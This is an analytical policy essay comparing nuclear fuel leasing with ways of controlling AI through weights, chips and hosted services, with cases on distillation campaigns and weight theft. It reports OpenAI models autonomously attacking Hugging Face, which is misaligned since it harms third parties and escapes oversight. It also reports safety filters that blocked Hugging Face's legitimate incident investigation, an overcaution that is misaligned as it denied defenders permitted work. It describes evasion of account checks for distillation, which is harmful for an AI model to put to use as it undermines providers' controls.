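Returning leased fuel worked as a control because the borrower no longer had it afterward. The AEC could tell from how much the Dutch returns weighed in 1957 and 1961 that the borrower had kept practically nothing. A recipient of an AI model's weights could send back every file and still have a complete copy.

Copying is also quick. A one-terabyte model, with a trillion parameters (individual weights) at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second would copy it in:

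8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A contract can require the recipient to delete the weights when the agreement ends, and an honest recipient will do so. The supplier could inspect the recipient's machines to confirm that the files are gone, but it would miss any copy on a drive it does not know about.

Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, in 2023. It announced the models in February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted noncommercial terms. About a week later, somebody posted the files on BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already saved. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can copy that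 much data in under two minutes.

Like the AEC, Meta had chosen its recipients and limited what they could do. But people who got the files from BitTorrent had never agreed to Meta's terms, so a single leak made those terms largely irrelevant. LLaMA was much weaker than current models, so the case is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how much harm follows.

### Chips as the closer match

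Chips are more like fuel. A supplier can count them, record their serial numbers and ship them back, and the recipient can't keep a copy. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a leading training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce.

Running a finished model takes far fewer. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them, which fit in one server, could hold the one-terabyte model:

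8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

One server might be enough to run a copied model for a small team, though serving millions of users would take many more. Controlling chips is therefore much better at stopping a recipient from training an advanced model than at stopping it from running a copied one.

A fuel supplier can refuse to supply more each time a reactor needs refueling, but a chip can do the same work for years and loses value mainly because newer chips are better. A chip supplier can threaten to withhold the next generation, but a recipient satisfied with its current chips may not care.

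Chips leave no spent material either. Taking back spent fuel removed the plutonium in it, but taking back a chip does not take the trained model away from the recipient, who can copy the weights elsewhere first. In this respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like the uranium.

Chips would be easier to take back than fuel because they leave no nuclear waste. The Department of Energy had to find ports and states willing to accept radioactive fuel, while a company that recalled its chips could put them in another data center.

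### Answers as a by-product

Customers keep the answers they get from a hosted model and can use them to help build a competing model through distillation. In the simplest version, a developer sends the stronger model a large number of requests, saves the answers and trains its own model to write similar ones. Selling a reactor's output differs in this respect, because a hospital cannot build a reactor from the isotopes it buys.

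Even so, the developer does not get an exact copy. AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original form of distillation trains a model to match another model's probabilities. Providers do not give customers the information this requires, so outsiders have to train on the text of the answers.

Most of the documented cases involve Chinese developers and American models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around OpenAI's API restrictions to extract hidden reasoning for its R1 model, released in early 2025. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in a February 2026 letter that Chinese companies had moved to more elaborate methods, which combined generated training data, large-scale filtering and further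 training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed public account from a provider, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. The companies concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. In some requests they asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and in others they asked it to grade answers. Both kinds of output can help train a model.

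SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, combines these figures with those from Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba, for a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. SCSP cautions that the numbers come from Anthropic and that nobody has independently verified them.

China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation is not confined to China. The same article cites a claim in the South China Morning Post that Thinking Machines, an American company, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. American developers also face complaints that they trained their models on other people's work without permission.

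### How far did the abilities carry over?

It is easier to count the answers collected for distillation than to measure how much they helped. The strongest claim is in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development and says it significantly shortened their timelines. The agencies call distillation the core because of the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of how hard the companies tried than of how much they gained.

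Some of their details are also doubtful. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

Lambert thinks the effect is smaller, though he accepts that the Claude data could have made a real difference for Moonshot and MiniMax. He estimates that they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, while Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion in a comparable stage of training. DeepSeek collected about 150,000 exchanges, which was barely enough for an experiment. Training on a stronger model's answers also sometimes makes a model worse, and developers have to work out which data helps.

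Much of the later training also depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the scores. The model in training has to make these attempts itself, so another model's answers cannot replace them. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is most useful for getting started in a new field and has become less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also calls distillation helpful but argues that Chinese developers would keep making progress without access to American models.

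The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Anthropic also had to take Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks in June 2026, which would have left Moonshot even less time.

Test results show that Chinese models are close to American ones in some areas and well behind in others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90%, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44%, compared with 78%.

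Overall, CAISI put V4 Pro about 8 months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's published test scores implied a gap of about 2 months, though DeepSeek conceded 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's estimate is probably the most reliable because it includes private tests, which developers cannot easily prepare for. But it doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of DeepSeek's own work.

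Kimi K3 was especially weak at attacking software. In a joint British and American evaluation, it averaged 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

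The Decoder suggests that Moonshot could not distill these skills because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks. If so, a provider that refuses dangerous requests also makes the abilities behind them harder to copy. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot may have put less work into this area.

Kimi K3 still completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Because its weights are open, neither Anthropic nor Moonshot could take back any ability it gained through distillation. The British testers warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

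Distillation probably helps a skilled developer catch up sooner in particular areas without giving it everything the original model can do, so its effect is much harder to predict than plutonium production. AEC staff could calculate how many grams of plutonium a reactor would make in a day, but nobody has a comparable formula for how much capability a developer gains from a million answers.

### Limiting what leaves

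A provider cannot take answers back, so it has to limit their value for training before sending them. One method is to alter the reasoning that accompanies an answer. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a model first writes sound reasoning, and a second step rewrites it to make it less useful as training material. Two small open models trained on the rewritten text performed worse than the same models trained on the original. Asking the first model to write poor training material changed the trained models' accuracy by at most 3%.

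The two models had only 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a large company's main model. A determined company could also test the answers before using them. The American security agencies say Chinese developers already check for such countermeasures.

Foreign groups can also get around a provider's checks on suspicious accounts by buying records of conversations from legitimate users, and Tom's Hardware reports that they have been doing so. If a provider alters answers only for accounts it suspects, these records contain the unaltered answers. The AEC could ask for plutonium back because it knew which reactor had made it, but an AI provider may never learn that a customer has sold the model's answers.

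### A breach under four arrangements

Suppose a government laboratory obtained one of these technologies for civilian research, and the supplier learns today that the laboratory is using it for a weapons program. The laboratory refuses to cooperate, and its government supports the laboratory. The table shows what the supplier could stop in each period.

| Arrangement | Within an hour | Within a month | Within a year | Out of reach |
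|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leased fuel | New orders | A 30-megawatt reactor with no spare fuel | Other reactors that run out of fuel | Fuel already delivered |
| Hosted model | Use through known accounts | Use through hidden accounts it can trace | Some access through resellers, if other companies help | Saved answers |
| Transferred weights | Updates, support and newer models | Little more | Use by companies that courts can reach | The laboratory's copy |
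| Rented chips | All work on those chips | Rentals from other owners who agree to refuse | Purchases of new chips, if governments restrict exports | Weights already copied elsewhere |

The AEC had the right to immediately cancel the 1961 fuel lease and refuse new orders, and it was not liable for late deliveries. Getting the fuel back would take much longer, even from a willing borrower, who normally had to give 60 days' notice before returning any and might have to wait for spent fuel to cool.

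If the fuel supply stopped, the 30-megawatt reactor could shut down within about a month, while the one-megawatt pool reactor could still be running a year later. In either case, the laboratory could still try to make a weapon from the uranium it already had.

The hosted provider has the most leverage if the laboratory depends on the model for its daily work. Closing the account stops that work immediately, unless the laboratory has another way to access the model. Anthropic found that resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

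Closing accounts does much less if the laboratory mainly wanted answers for distillation. According to SCSP, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's operators produced 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026, a period of 45 days. The average rate was:

28,800,000 / (45 × 24) ≈ 27,000 exchanges an hour

At that rate, cutting the operators off an hour sooner would have reduced their total by about a thousandth, while finding them a month sooner would have reduced it by two thirds. For distillation, how quickly the provider detects the breach matters much more than how quickly it can respond.

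A supplier that has handed over weights can do very little. The laboratory's copy will fall behind newer models, but it will keep working as well as it did on the first day, which may be good enough for the weapons program.

The owner of rented chips can cut a laboratory off from its model's weights if the only copy is still on the rented machines. If the laboratory has already copied the weights elsewhere, disconnecting it stops only the work at that site. The laboratory could not train a large new model without finding many more chips, but it could run the existing one on a single server somewhere else.

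### The provider's own security

A hosted provider has this control only as long as nobody else has the weights. If someone steals them, the provider is in the same position as a supplier that handed them over, except that the thief hasn't agreed to any terms. The provider may also take a long time to notice the theft, because copying a model leaves the original files in place, while stealing uranium leaves a shortage in the supplier's stocks.

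The risk grows with each cloud company that runs the model and each employee who can read the weights. Belfield judged in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop criminal syndicates. That assessment may be out of date, but it suggests that providers were then far from being able to stop a hostile government.

One defense takes advantage of the difference in size between a model and its answers. The provider can restrict how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If it allows only 10 megabits a second, copying the one-terabyte model takes:

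8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

The same line could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of answers a second, because each token takes only about four bytes. The theft would take nine days, which gives the provider a reasonable chance of noticing it, though an employee with permission to change the limit could get around it.

The provider also has to control what the model does while it is running, which is not a concern with uranium. Keeping the weights private is not enough to do this. In July 2026, models whose weights OpenAI had not given to anyone acted on their own and attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models.

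## Would recipients accept depending on a hosted service?

The provider of a hosted service can end a customer's access within minutes. A government that fears this may choose a weaker model it can run itself, or pay to develop its own. The provider then has no control over how that government uses AI.

*Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979) described the same problem with reactor fuel. Besides paying for the fuel, a buyer may have to accept a "sovereign" cost, a limit on its freedom that the selling country demands. Contracts can divide ordinary commercial risks between buyer and seller, but they cannot protect a buyer if a foreign government changes its terms. Neff and Jacoby warned that insecure supply gave countries a reason to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, which would bring them closer to weapons material.

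### The American order book in 1974

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. In May 1973 the AEC tightened its terms. Customers had to sign eight years before their first delivery, up from about one year, and commit to at least ten years of supply. Utilities that wanted their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until June 30, 1974, to sign.

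According to GAO, the AEC's three plants could supply reactors with a total capacity of about 320,000 megawatts if they used more natural uranium for each unit of product. By the deadline the AEC had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. That left it short by:

273,000 + 91,000 − 320,000 = 44,000 megawatts

The AEC had already stopped signing contracts on June 9. Its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress on June 25 that the agency had reached the limit of its contracting authority. In *Opening Statement*, Ray (1974) also said she wanted private American companies to build the next plants. She questioned whether the country should seek foreign sales at prices based on what its plants had cost in the 1940s and 1950s.

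During the suspension, the AEC still signed provisional contracts for two reactors in Iran and one each in Egypt and Israel, because President Richard Nixon had promised them. On August 6 it decided the other requests, giving standard contracts to all 15 American ones and 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The remaining 45 got contracts that depended on American regulators approving the use of recycled plutonium as fuel, which would reduce demand for enrichment. Nixon promised to supply those customers whether or not the regulators approved.

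The agreements for cooperation promised foreign customers "equitable access", which American officials had always explained as first come, first served. Strict order of application would have given Japan standard contracts for 25 of its 27 requests and Western Europe for one of its 33. The AEC instead moved five contracts from Japan to France, Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico. The change was arguably fairer, but it also showed customers that the United States would change its rule when capacity ran short.

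After that, the AEC took no more long-term orders. It expected private companies to meet later demand, but none had firmly committed to building a plant.

### What the closure can explain

The dates do not support the claim, made in many accounts, that European enrichment began because of the closure. Wald, in *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*, writes that European customers built their own plants after the United States stopped offering them enriched uranium. He blames the United States Enrichment Corporation, though the AEC made the decision. Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*, says the closure forced foreign governments to develop competing plants.

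| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1970 | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands sign the Treaty of Almelo, the basis for Urenco |
| 1973 | France and several partner countries form Eurodif |
| March 1974 | The AEC's Brussels office reports little European interest in American contracts |
| June 9, 1974 | The AEC suspends signing |
| August 6, 1974 | The AEC announces contracts for all pending requests and ends long-term contracting |
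| Summer 1978 | The United States offers a new type of contract |

Europeans were holding back in March 1974, partly because Urenco and Eurodif were firming up their plans and partly because they wanted to avoid long commitments to the AEC so that they could buy from the new plants once these were ready. Ray told Congress that plans for enrichment abroad had become much firmer over the past year. One motive was probably commercial. Neff and Jacoby think countries starting to export reactors saw the American enrichment monopoly as a handicap, since a reactor is easier to sell with fuel.

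On May 30, the Brussels office still expected requests for only seven European reactors, but a month later it had requests for 33. GAO could not fully explain the rush. However, Urenco had delayed the date it would reach full capacity, and after the 1973 oil crisis France planned more reactors than its share of Eurodif could fuel. So countries that were building their own enrichment plants also wanted American supply.

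Despite the closure, all of these applicants were offered some kind of contract. The closure mattered more for reactors that would need fuel later, and for confidence in the supplier. GAO wrote only that it "may have further encouraged" foreign suppliers, which seems about right. It probably helped Urenco and Eurodif find customers and commit to larger plants, but it was not the reason they existed.

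It is also weak evidence about control. The AEC closed its order books because of a shortage and a plan to bring in private companies, not to restrict what customers did with the fuel. Events after the books reopened are more relevant.

### Customers who left a cheaper supplier

In July 1979 William Voigt, an Energy Department official, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that utilities had ended American contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish reactor, together worth about $1 billion (NRC transcript, *Proposed Briefing By DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters*, 1979). The Germans had moved to Urenco and the Spaniards to Eurodif, in which Spain had a share. A paper in the NRC's files lists four more lost German and Spanish contracts, but in those cases the nuclear projects had stalled or ended.

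Voigt said American enrichment was $20 to $30 cheaper per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment effort. GAO's figure for a 1,000-megawatt reactor is about 100,000 units a year, so by leaving, the owner of a reactor that size gave up:

100,000 × $20 to $30 = $2 million to $3 million a year

Voigt accepted that the German government had pressed its utilities to use Urenco, but the utilities had also told him they were worried about getting the fuel out of the United States. The 1978 nonproliferation law had added conditions to exports, and soon after it passed, one European shipment was held up for three or four months. This supports the objection better than the 1974 closure does, because here the customers were reacting to a control. We cannot tell how many would have left without their government's pressure.

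Most customers stayed. About 98% of those with the rigid contracts introduced in 1973 said they wanted to convert to the 1978 version, which shared more of the risk with the government. This suggests they disliked the old terms more than they disliked the supplier.

The shortage turned out to exist mainly on paper. Asked whether reactors could ever have used the fuel at the rate in the contracts, Voigt agreed that they could not. Utilities had ordered for every reactor they might build, because they feared being left without fuel. By 1985, Montange reports, the non-communist world could produce 41.5 million separative work units a year and needed about 22 million. Roughly three quarters of the surplus was American:

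(41.5 million − 22 million) × 0.75 ≈ 14.6 million units

That would have fueled about 146 large reactors. The United States had turned customers away because it lacked capacity, and a decade later it could not sell the capacity it had.

The competing enrichment suppliers stayed in business. A British minister told the House of Lords that Urenco had concluded 40 enrichment contracts with foreign customers since 1973 (Hansard 1989). World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels* puts Urenco's orders at 21.3 billion euros, with contracts running into the 2040s.

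### Hosted models that refused or disappeared

The clearest AI case is that of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked in July 2026. Its security team wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

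The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials mentioned in the log never left its systems. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) says that a single unnamed American model had refused, while Hugging Face writes of several models and providers.

Hugging Face did not know at the time whose models had attacked it. On July 21, five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI (2026) connected the incident to its own testing. OpenAI's hosted models had carried out the attack, and the safeguards on hosted models then hindered the investigation.

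Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test, before an emergency, a capable model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch, since distributing open models is its business. A hospital in the same position might have had no suitable machines and nobody who knew how to set up the model.

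A customer can also lose a service without sending a suspicious request. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off even Americans who were allowed to use them, and customers had to wait or move to another model. This gives anyone outside the United States more reason to worry than an overly strict filter does, because the provider had no choice.

Government pressure may also change what developers offer. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* cites reports that American reviews of new models are pushing some developers toward open weights, because nobody can be forced to switch those off. OpenMined promotes its own technology for sharing control over AI, and its evidence here is secondhand.

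### How good is the alternative?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months. Either lag is short compared with the roughly eight years it took to build a new uranium enrichment plant. A government that loses access to a hosted model can download an open-weight one the same day, if it has the chips to run it.

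The average lag obscures large differences between tasks. A model several months old may be adequate for translating documents or answering routine questions from the public. The gap can be much wider for finding and exploiting software flaws, as Kimi K3's poor results against Chrome suggest. A hosted provider therefore has the most influence over customers who need the most advanced abilities, including some of the most dangerous, and rather little over everyone else.

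A customer of a hosted model is more exposed in the short run than a customer of leased fuel. Neff and Jacoby estimated that a country could lose its enrichment supply and still run its reactors normally for several years, because fuel takes so long to make and utilities keep stocks. A hosted-model customer has no such stock, so any work that depends on the model stops when the customer loses access.

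Users of open models also depend on someone continuing to publish them. According to OpenMined, China is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its most capable systems, and the United States is reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Neither measure could erase copies that users already have, but a country that relied on free Chinese models could be left without newer versions.

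### Why governments want their own models

Fear of a cutoff is only one reason for a country to build its own AI. Dennis and colleagues also describe a wish for technological self-determination, because most countries risk relying on foreign systems for public services and economic growth while having little say in how those systems develop.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues from the recipient's side that a country using a foreign service sends its data abroad and gains no ability to adapt the model to its own language, laws and institutions. He adds that falling prices do not solve this, because cheap access still leaves the country dependent on the provider.

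He also argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative makes AI less safe, because users move to informal channels or to providers under looser rules. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, which American prosecutors uncovered in 2025, and a survey of security managers in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Although both examples show people getting around restrictions, they don't show a country giving up a hosted service because it feared losing it, so the argument is plausible but not yet well supported.

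Owning a data center would not make most countries independent either. A government can keep its data at home and still need foreign chips, and usually a foreign model to run on them. Gomes cites research that found cloud data centers with AI chips in only 30 countries, and an estimate that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%.

### The case for accepting dependence

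Going by those figures, most governments seem to have little choice. Very few can afford to train a leading model, and a government that spent heavily on a mediocre national model might have served its citizens better by buying access to a good one. Gomes concedes that using AI is quickly becoming cheaper. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

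Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary commerce will spread AI widely without an effort to share it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries by early 2025. Customers accepted those services with no guarantee of supply, presumably because they were useful and cost little to try.

Businesses seem to hedge rather than leave. OpenMined cites a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers in which 37% said their companies used five or more models. European utilities hedged similarly in June 1974, when they signed up for American enrichment while their governments were building their own plants.

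Recipients will probably rely on hosted models for ordinary work and keep a fallback for anything they cannot risk losing. Defense ministries that insist on their own copy are an exception. The objection therefore does not rule out hosting, but a provider that cuts customers off often, or without explanation, will have fewer customers whose use it can control.

### What could make a hosted service dependable?

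Long-term contracts are the simplest remedy. A provider could promise a fixed amount of computing capacity for five years, a price formula, and a year's notice before retiring a model. The provider would give up some commercial freedom but could still refuse harmful requests and suspend customers who broke the rules. The contracts should let customers reduce their orders. Otherwise customers may book far more than they need, as utilities did in 1974.

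However, such a contract would not bind the provider's government. India had a thirty-year agreement for Tarapur's fuel, but a change in American law ended it. Voigt wanted to solve this by matching five-year fuel contracts with five-year export licenses, and the NRC had recently given Mexico something similar for its reactors at Laguna Verde. An equivalent license for AI would protect customers better than any company's promise. The government would no longer review each sale, but it could keep the right to revoke the license for a serious breach.

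A recipient can use several providers without any of them giving up formal control. Each provider's threat to withdraw becomes weaker, and a user refused by one can try the next. But the protection is limited, because one order from Washington could stop all the providers if they are American, and Hugging Face's account suggests that different companies' filters may block the same material.

A provider could also publish its grounds for suspension, a deadline for giving reasons, and a way to appeal. It could then no longer cut someone off for an unlisted reason, which is the power that worries customers most. It could keep the right to act immediately in an emergency and explain afterward. But published rules help only if the supplier follows them even when that is inconvenient, which the AEC did not do in 1974.

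Clear rules would not have helped Hugging Face, because its request looked exactly like the misuse the filters were meant to stop. OpenMined proposes that a customer in this position send proof that the logs come from its own systems and that an authorized team is studying them. The provider could then allow a narrow exception. It would give up very little control, because it would still make the decision, but it would have to trust whoever vouched for the customer. OpenMined is still testing its approach.

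An international body that decided on cutoffs would take much more control away from the provider. Gomes wants an institution for AI somewhat like the IAEA. If such a body had to approve every suspension in advance, a provider might have to keep serving a customer it believed was preparing an attack. It would be safer to let the provider suspend service first and have the body review the decision within days. Even then, the body could not restore service if the provider's own government had forbidden it.

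The IAEA's record as a go-between is mixed. In 1974 Mexico and Yugoslavia used it to arrange uranium enrichment in the United States, under agreements in which the agency guaranteed nothing. But the AEC put both countries at the front of the queue because of those agreements. If it had followed the order of application, Mexico would have received only conditional contracts. The agency's involvement made the American promise harder to set aside, although the agency had no fuel of its own to offer.

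The IAEA now owns a reserve of up to 90 tons of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to load one large power reactor. A member country that is complying with its safeguards agreement can buy from the reserve if political or other exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy fuel on the ordinary market. Other suppliers keep control of their own fuel, and the reserve is too small to replace them for long.

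An AI reserve would be a copy of the model's weights held by an independent custodian. If the custodian gave the weights to a customer after an unjustified cutoff, the provider would permanently lose control of that model. The custodian could instead run the model for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while the customer found a replacement. The provider would then lose the power to stop service immediately, and thieves would have another site to target, but the customer would never receive the weights.

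The cheapest reserve is the one Hugging Face recommends, an open-weight model that the customer has already tested on machines it controls. A group of smaller countries could share the machines. The hosted provider would lose only some of its leverage, and customers might be more willing to depend on the better hosted model if they knew they could manage without it for a while.
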